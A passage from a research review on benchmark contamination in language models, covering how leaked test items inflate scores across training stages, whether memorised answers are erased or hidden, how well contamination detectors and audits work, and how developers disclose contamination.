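After supervised fine-tuning, the gap grew on the contaminated benchmarks but not on the related ones, which suggests inflated scores. After reinforcement learning, it also grew on the related benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval, though by less. In larger models, d was higher after supervised fine-tuning but lower, and even negative, after reinforcement learning. Kocyigit and Yildirim infer that larger models trained with reinforcement learning turn leaked data into more general skills.

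That inference may not hold, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems. Some of its questions may be semantic duplicates of leaked items, so a gain on them could still come from memorisation. HumanEval avoids this problem but differs from MBPP in difficulty.

The two methods also used different prompt formats. The supervised examples had the same format as the leaked items and the final tests, while reinforcement learning used another, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. Supervised fine-tuning may have brought back more of the leaked information simply because it reinforced the original format. Running both methods with the same prompts would test this explanation.

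### How certain is the return?

Kocyigit and Yildirim give a 95% confidence interval for each gap. With n test items, its half-width is

1.96 √[A_cont(1 − A_cont)/n + A_clean(1 − A_clean)/n]

On the 1,319 items of GSM8K, with accuracies between 30% and 50%, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two accuracies is 3.5 to 3.8 points. A single gap of 2 to 4 points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The change in the gap from the end of pretraining to the end of post-training is even less certain.

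The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models answer the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison would probably give a narrower interval. However, the intervals leave out variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the gaps. Magar and Schwartz averaged ten fine-tuning runs and found that exploitation depended on the random seed. Two of the three seeds with the most exploitation were also among the three with the lowest held-out accuracy.

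After reinforcement learning, the contaminated version scored higher on GSM8K in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in 16. This agreement between models is better evidence than any single gap, and it makes it likely that the contamination effect really returned. Repeated runs are needed to estimate the size of the return.

### Contamination during fine-tuning, followed by clean training

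*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tests what happens when the leak comes later in training. The supervised fine-tuning data included half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on clean problems. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Stage | Contaminated | Clean | Gap |
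|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After fine-tuning | 47.2% | 38.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 40.5% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 33.3% | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After clean reinforcement learning | 41.7% | 35.4% | 6.3 |

After reinforcement learning, about 57% of the gap remained for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The paper reports a gap of 7.1 points for Qwen, but it compares the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had none, so it counts the ordinary benefit of reinforcement learning as inflation. The averages include two sets of only 30 problems each, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may be noise.

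Four more epochs of supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not quickly remove the inflation either. Accuracy kept rising, although training on clean data can raise accuracy even without contamination. Such short stages give a model little time to forget.

Reinforcement learning made the contamination harder to detect, because the model became almost as confident on held-out items as on seen ones. The score stayed high while the usual statistical traces faded, which is the reverse of the pattern in pretraining. A small gap in loss or confidence between seen and held-out items is therefore weak evidence that a score is sound.

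### When uninformative rewards raise scores

Leaked answers also seem to resurface in models that nobody contaminated on purpose. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so it had very probably trained on much of MATH-500.

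Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. Wu and colleagues attribute the MATH-500 gains to recall of leaked answers. But the standard chat format had lowered the base model's starting score, and much of the later rise only brought it back to what it could already do without that format.

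Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside the same model. During training with incorrect rewards, perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell while perplexity on the full text rose. They traced retrieval of the answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and scaling certain neurons there could strengthen or weaken the effect. This is good evidence that training can make stored answers easier to retrieve. However, they treat every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion, and how much the model was originally exposed to the benchmark is unknown.

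### Hidden or erased?

When contaminated and clean models score the same, the information may be gone or merely out of reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. If Y is the answer to a question that nobody could guess and θ is the model's final weights, the information is gone only if

I(θ; Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. In other words, a different answer in the training data would not have led to predictably different weights. Bordt and colleagues' finding that the effect of contamination faded to nothing concerns the score, which is a weaker condition.

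Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those in only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as the same fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. The fine-tuning data did not include the old facts, so the recovery must have come from stored information.

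Their explanation is that the new examples push all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction. To a first approximation, each representation h changes at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −s δ

where s measures how much structure all the facts share and δ is the average error signal from the new ones. The shift favours the new kind of answer but leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift shrinks and the old answers become accessible again. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and these cause the lasting loss. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, likewise find that models forget duplicated texts because other training pulls against them.

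Some of the information a model memorised can therefore be erased while some is only hidden. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results are consistent with this, but we cannot tell from them how much was erased, because post-training may recover only part of what remains.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning methods, which are designed to make a model lose information, remove it or only hide it. They retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on the others. For facts from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, so most of the information had only been hidden. For invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning, it recovered less than 35% with two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% after the same retraining, so those two methods left little sign of the information. The study used only one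 set of fine-tuned facts, and ordinary forgetting may work differently from deliberate unlearning.

Testing whether fine-tuning brings back memorised items requires a control model that never saw them. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a study that claimed to recover books through fine-tuning but had no such control, since short matches and prompts that give away the text can be mistaken for memorisation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a control in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on email addresses, trained them further, which lowered recall, and then fine-tuned them on addresses the models had generated themselves. Recall rose from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the real addresses, but did not rise in a matched model that had never seen them. The recovery was much weaker for random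 associations, so it may not extend to benchmark answers that follow no pattern.

For a benchmark, a researcher could leak half of the items, continue clean training until the gap closes, and then fine-tune both the contaminated model and a clean one on some of the leaked items. Let V be the remaining leaked items and H the held-out ones. The recovered memory is

R = [A_cont(V) − A_cont(H)] − [A_clean(V) − A_clean(H)]

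The subtraction removes differences in difficulty between V and H, and any gain from practising the format that is equal in both groups. The information was hidden if R is clearly above zero, and may be gone if R is near zero, although Deeb and Roger warn that retraining could also fail to recover it when each fact is hidden separately. Kocyigit and Yildirim could not calculate R because they leaked every test item, and no published experiment seems to have calculated it for a benchmark.

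## How do these relationships help in judging how serious a contamination is?

A model can count as contaminated whether its score hardly moved or doubled. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, on half of the GSM8K test set. They used full fine-tuning with batches of 16 and varied other parts of the training setup. Each cell below gives accuracy on the leaked half and on the other half, with the gap in brackets.

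| Recipe | Llama 2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs at 1×10⁻⁵ | 38.9 / 23.3 (15.5) | 60.1 / 53.6 (6.5) |
| 5 epochs at 5×10⁻⁵ | 92.1 / 12.7 (79.4) | 79.5 / 43.5 (36.0) |
| 5 epochs at 1×10⁻⁴ | 73.3 / 3.3 (70.0) | 82.3 / 20.0 (62.3) |
| 1 epoch at 5×10⁻⁵ | 25.2 / 17.3 (7.9) | 55.4 / 46.4 (9.0) |
| 1 epoch, with OpenOrca examples added | 69.8 / 19.1 (50.7) | 59.8 / 47.7 (12.1) |

The leaked fraction was 50% in every run, yet the gap ranged from 6 to 79 points. Raising the learning rate from 1×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ made the gap about five times as large in both models. These runs give more direct evidence about leaked test items than the learning-rate experiments described earlier, but each setting was run only once.

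The last row is puzzling because Llama 2 had a much larger gap after one epoch with clean data than after one epoch without it. Dilution should have reduced the gap. The description of that recipe doesn't include the amount of clean data or the number of copies of the leaked items, so those items may have appeared more than once.

### From the leaked fraction to the inflated score

The formula used earlier for the MuSR mixture applies to any benchmark, because a score is an average over items:

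inflation = c × G_leaked + (1 − c) × G_other

G_leaked and G_other are the average gains on the leaked items and on the rest, compared with a model that had the same training without the leaked items. If training on the leaked items does not affect the others, G_other is zero and

inflation ≈ c × G_leaked

The gain per leaked item depends on the number of exposures, the share of test items, the learning rate, model size and later training. It is also limited because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If a fraction c of the test items leaked and the clean model would score b% on them, contamination can raise the overall score by at most c × (100 − b) points. With 2% of the items leaked and a clean accuracy of 60% on those items, the score can rise by no more than 0.8 points, even if the model memorises every leaked item.

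The approximation fails when G_other is not zero. In the MuSR experiments, training on half of the benchmark raised accuracy equally on both halves, so the true inflation was twice the estimate. Heavy fine-tuning can instead lower accuracy on the half not used for training. Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. After five epochs at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴, it scored 82.3% on the leaked half and 20.0% on the other, an average of 51.1%. Its overall score therefore fell by almost 8 points, even though the gap between the halves was 62 points.

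The estimate of c may also be far too low, because a search for exact matches misses semantic duplicates. Leaked items may be easier than the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. If so, an assessor who removes the leaked problems and rescores the model would be testing it on a harder set, and would mistake part of the drop in score for inflation.

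### The same 500 items under two recipes

Suppose 500 items of a 1,000-item benchmark leak into a fine-tuning set, and a clean model would score about 55%. In the light recipe, the developer trains for one epoch on a large set that contains each leaked item once. In the heavy recipe, the developer trains for five epochs at a higher learning rate on a smaller set that contains each leaked item four times.

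| | Light recipe | Heavy recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Copies of each leaked item (r) | 1 | 4 |
| Epochs (E) | 1 | 5 |
| Learning rate (full fine-tuning) | 1×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Share (p) | 500 / 100,000 = 0.5% | 2,000 / 40,000 = 5% |
| Leaked fraction (c) | 50% | 50% |
| Exposures (k) | 1 | 20 |
| Plausible gain per leaked item | 0 to 9 points | 12 to 44 points |
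| Plausible inflation of the whole score | 0 to 5 points | 6 to 31 points |

An overlap check would give the same result for both, namely that half of the benchmark is in the training data.

The range for the heavy recipe comes from the MuSR mixture after five epochs, which had the same p, c and k. Accuracy on seen items was 12 to 44 points above the clean run in the three models tested, and multiplying by c gives 6 to 22 points. In one model the held-out items also improved by 17 points, which raises the upper end to 31.

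For the light recipe, the lower end comes from the LLaVA experiment in which test items made up 0.1% of the training data and each appeared once. Accuracy did not rise. The upper end comes from Dekoninck and colleagues' one-epoch runs, which showed gaps of 8 and 9 points. Those gaps are probably too large for this case, because the models trained only on test items and at five times the light recipe's learning rate.

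These ranges are judgements based on a handful of runs, not confidence intervals. Some models memorise much faster than others. Yi-1.5-34B learned most of the answers in RepliQA from three exposures, and a model like that could exceed the range for the light recipe. If the other items did not improve, the most either recipe could add to the score would be 0.5 × 45, or 22.5 points. Sampling error on a 1,000-item score near 55% is about 3 points either way, so the light recipe's effect could easily go unnoticed, while the heavy recipe's effect would change most rankings.

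### What an assessor needs to know

To make such an estimate for a real model, an assessor needs the following:

- Which items leaked, whether the answers leaked with them, and whether the copies are exact or reworded.
- The number of copies, the number and length of the other training examples, and the number of epochs.
- The peak learning rate, schedule and batch size, the LoRA settings if any, and roughly where in the run the items appeared.
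- The training that followed, and how the developer chose the final checkpoint.
- The score of a clean model on the same items.

The clean model's score is the most useful detail if that model was trained with the same recipe but without the leaked data, because subtracting it from the contaminated model's score then gives the inflation. The other details help to predict the inflation when nobody has trained such a model, and to judge whether a later training stage might change it.

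How auditors searched for contamination also matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, recommends recording what kind of overlap they looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and checked for false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. A finding of "no contamination detected" then applies only to one method with one level of access, and is not evidence that the training data were clean.

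An assessor who has only the finished model can estimate the size of the gap but not the amount of exposure that produced it. Phi-2 had a gap of 9.0 points after one epoch at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ and 6.5 points after five epochs at 1×10⁻⁵. The sampling error on each gap is more than 5 points, so the assessor could not tell these two models apart by their gaps, even though one had seen the test items five times as often. This may not matter for interpreting the current score, but it does matter for predicting the effect of further fine-tuning.

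### Estimating inflation from scores alone

ConStat, the method that Dekoninck and colleagues propose, estimates the response by comparing a model's score on the benchmark with its score on a similar reference benchmark. A simple subtraction would not work, because one of the two may be harder. ConStat therefore uses the scores of about 20 other models to correct for difficulty:

δ = S_D − F_D⁻¹(F_ref(S_ref))

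S_D and S_ref are the model's scores on the benchmark and on the reference. F_ref converts the reference score into a rank among the other models, and F_D⁻¹ gives the score that a model of that rank gets on the benchmark. In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference, which corresponds to 37% on the benchmark. The model scores 72% on the benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. ConStat repeats the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to measure the uncertainty in this estimate.

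Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 deliberately contaminated models, using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo as the reference. ConStat detected 98% of the models, and its estimates correlated closely with the true performance gaps between leaked and unleaked items (r² = 0.94). The best of the five older detectors they compared it with found 71%, even though four of the five had the unrealistic advantage of thresholds tuned on clean items.

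Although the estimates correlate highly with the true gaps, 17 of the 18 estimates on GSM8K were too high, and the average estimate was 3.6 points above the true gap. An error of that size hardly matters for a gap of 79 points, but it matters more for small gaps. For Llama 2 after one epoch, the estimate was 11.9 points and the true gap was 7.9. The only contaminated model that ConStat failed to detect was the Phi-2 model trained at the lowest learning rate, for which the estimate was 2.3 points and the true gap was 6.5.

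Small effects are also hard to distinguish from zero. For Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, ConStat's estimate was 2.7 points, with a 95% lower bound of −1.7. With the light recipe in the worked case, half of the benchmark would be clean and the average effect would be below 5 points, so ConStat would often miss the contamination.

The contamination ConStat can detect depends on the reference benchmark. When Llama 2 was trained on reworded GSM8K items for five epochs, ConStat's estimate was −6.8 points with a reworded reference and 55.7 points with newly written questions. Even with newly written questions, the estimate stays near zero if training on leaked items improves performance on all questions of that type, as it did on MuSR, because the reference score rises too.

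A different benchmark of the same skill would reveal that kind of inflation, but it can also cause false alarms. With MathQA as the reference, ConStat estimated 39 points of inflation on GSM8K for the original Phi-2. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the real reason is the difference in format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires an immediate choice.

### How well do detectors work at low doses?

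Other detectors look for traces of training in a model's probabilities, sampled answers or internal activations. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested several of them on models trained for three epochs on 300 clean GSM8K problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of another 100. The table shows how accurately two detectors separated those 100 problems from 100 unseen ones in Pythia-410M, where guessing gives 50%.

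| Training method | Detector | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, width 8 | Sampled answers | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| LoRA, width 8 | Perplexity | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| LoRA, width 256 | Sampled answers | 50% | 59% | 92% |
| LoRA, width 256 | Perplexity | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning | Sampled answers | 50% | 51% | 96% |
| Full fine-tuning | Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

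The first detector, CDD, samples 50 answers to each question and checks how many are nearly identical to the model's most probable answer. It works only once the model has memorised an item so well that it keeps producing the same text. Perplexity changes earlier, as we would expect if loss falls before the model can recall an item verbatim.

Even the lowest dose here is fairly high. One copy means three exposures and a share of 25%, and all the models trained at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴, which is very high for full fine-tuning. The perfect score for perplexity is therefore little evidence that it would detect one exposure at 1×10⁻⁵. The 58% with the smaller LoRA is also weak evidence of detection. Sela chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, and with 100 items in each group, a detector that couldn't tell the groups apart would average about 54% under that procedure.

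Detectors based on internal activations do no better at low doses. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) cites an earlier probe that scored 54.0 for one copy and 51.9 for two, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Braun's own method found no contamination in deliberately contaminated models at either dose tested. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but not after allowing for the uncertainty in a correction (p = 0.0745). Braun suggests that models may need a minimum number of exposures before their activations distinguish familiar items.

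The number of items limits detection as well. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive how many items, m, an audit needs for an 80% chance of detecting contamination with a 5% false-positive rate:

m ≈ [2.486 / (c × e)]²

Here e is the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and clean items, measured in standard deviations of the clean scores. The formula assumes a large set of comparable clean items. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on four copies of questions from SQuAD, a reading test. The resulting e was about 1 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and zero for copies of the answers alone.

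With e = 1, an audit needs about 25 items if half of them leaked, 620 if a tenth leaked and 62,000 if one in a hundred did. On a 1,000-item benchmark, the smallest detectable leaked fraction is about 8%. A lower dose reduces e, and at e = 0.2 the smallest detectable fraction rises to 39%. An audit that finds no contamination is therefore informative only if the auditors also report the smallest leaked fraction they could have detected.

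The formula is too optimistic when m is small. Shihab and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of model and text, and the actual chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. Simulating the planned test on items known to be seen or clean gave much better estimates. But outside auditors of a closed model usually don't have such items, so they cannot calculate e.

Access to the model's probabilities reduces the number of items needed for a confident result. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a deliberately contaminated mathematics model with samples of different sizes. Probability-based measures gave a confident result with 50 to 100 items, while accuracy needed 200 to 500 and the consistency of sampled answers about 1,000. These figures come from one model on one benchmark, and lighter contamination would require more items.

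Realistic audits often fail for other reasons. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied three detectors to 25 models and got 201 correct results out of 335. One detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares suspect items with items that the model has certainly not seen. It wrongly flagged parts of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, as training data for OLMo 2, probably because the suspect items differed from the unseen ones in difficulty or style. It was right in 12 of 18 tests on OLMo 2, but answering "not contaminated" every time would have been right in 15, since only three tests involved data the model had trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues did not vary the dose, so their results do not show how much of the failure comes from weak memorisation.

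### Is a small overlap negligible?

Model developers often argue that small amounts of contamination have a negligible effect, and the pretraining experiments partly support this. Bordt and colleagues found that most of the gain from four copies disappeared after a modest amount of further pretraining, and Schaeffer and colleagues saw little change in accuracy on written solutions with up to about 10 copies. A few items that leak early in a run of trillions of tokens are unlikely to affect the score much if the developer does not train on them again.

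However, these experiments concern pretraining, and the argument is much weaker for fine-tuning, where the share of test items is usually larger and less training on clean data follows. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, so an effect that is negligible in a small model may matter in a large one. And a gap that closes during pretraining can reopen after post-training.

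Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, take the opposite position, arguing that even a small fraction of contaminated data in a trillion-token corpus can substantially compromise a benchmark. They cite Magar and Schwartz's study, but it does not support such a strong claim, since exploitation was almost absent in the more diluted of the runs described earlier.

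A better argument for the strict position is that outsiders cannot put a limit on the effect. The ceiling of c × (100 − b) is useful only if we know c and the other items do not improve. For a closed model, we usually don't know c or whether the other items improved. Shihab and colleagues note that some exposure may leave no trace in the outputs that a contamination test examines, so a clean result does not limit c either.

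The two positions therefore apply to different cases. If a documented 1% of the test items were in the training data, contamination raises the score by less than one percentage point, unless training on those items also helps with the rest. If the overlap is unknown, the inflation has no such limit, and a developer's assurance that the effect is negligible is weak evidence without a comparison with a clean model or details of how much the model trained on the test items.

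Al-Lawati and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by publishing benchmark questions only as a model's internal representations, from which the model can start an answer but which are not suitable for ordinary training. Each benchmark would then need a reliable way to translate these representations for other models. They outline possible methods but have not shown that these would preserve benchmark scores.

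### What developers disclose

Public documents rarely contain enough information to calculate a dose. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, collected 41 documents, including system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Two outside coders examined the first capability score in each, and 38 documents remained in the analysis. Only 5% fully described how the evaluators had dealt with test items in the training data, and another 16% mentioned the subject without the required detail. System cards disclosed the least of the three kinds.

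The percentages are approximate because the coders agreed on this question in only 69% of the documents they used to measure agreement. The study also did not record whether documents gave the number of copies, the number of epochs or the learning rate. But about four fifths of the documents said nothing about controls on leaked test items, so they are very unlikely to have given these details.

Angulo and colleagues propose a standard disclosure form on which developers would mark each of five kinds of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. The "unknown" option is useful because it lets developers show that they considered a question but could not answer it. But the form has no fields for the leaked fraction, exposures, share or learning rate, so a completed form could still leave readers unable to tell the light recipe from the heavy one.

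Descriptions of filtering don't show how much leaked test data a model was trained on, because filters miss most semantic duplicates. In Spiesberger and colleagues' tests on CodeForces, the filter described for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% of these duplicates, and Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8%. Publishing the training data is more informative because outsiders can then count the leaked items, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for ZebraLogic.

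### An experiment that varies the dose properly

No published experiment varies the share of test items, the number of exposures and the learning rate together on leaked and held-out halves of a benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues changed one setting at a time and ran each setting once. Sela combined different numbers of copies, epochs, model sizes and training methods, but used a single learning rate, and the share of test items rose with the number of copies.

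A suitable experiment would start with a benchmark written after the base model's training cutoff and kept private, so that the model could not have seen it. The researchers would remove near-duplicates and divide the items randomly into two halves. They would add the first half to the fine-tuning data in some runs and the second half in others, which cancels any difference in difficulty between them.

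The share cannot vary on its own. If L items leak and the model processes T training examples in total, counting every epoch, then

p × T = k × L

If 500 leaked items are each seen four times, they make up 5% of a run of 40,000 examples or 1% of a run of 200,000. The lower share therefore comes with a longer run and wider gaps between exposures. Leaking only 100 items also gives a share of 1% but keeps the run at 40,000 examples. Both comparisons are necessary. If the gain per leaked item falls in the longer run but not in the run with fewer items, the length of the run or the gaps between exposures are more likely causes than the share itself.

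Three shares (1%, 5% and 25%), three exposure counts (1, 4 and 16) and three learning rates make 27 combinations. Each combination needs about five random seeds, because a single gap measured on two halves of 500 items has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Each contaminated run also needs a matching clean run with the same seed, length, learning rate and order of clean examples. Shihab and colleagues used five such pairs for each kind of leaked material. Items whose answers alone had leaked seemed slightly more familiar to the model than held-out items, but the clean runs showed the same difference, so it was not evidence of an effect from the leak. A third group of runs could replace the leaked items with newly written questions of the same type, to measure how much of any gain comes from practice with that type of question.

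With 500 leaked items, running the 27 combinations with five seeds and a matching clean run for each would take about 39 million training examples, or about 12 billion tokens at 300 tokens per example. At the speed of Wei and colleagues' pretraining runs, an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 900 GPU-hours, about an eighth of what they used to train one model of that size. Small fine-tuning batches would be less efficient, and the series with fewer leaked items, the practice runs and further model sizes would add to the total, but many research groups would still have enough compute.
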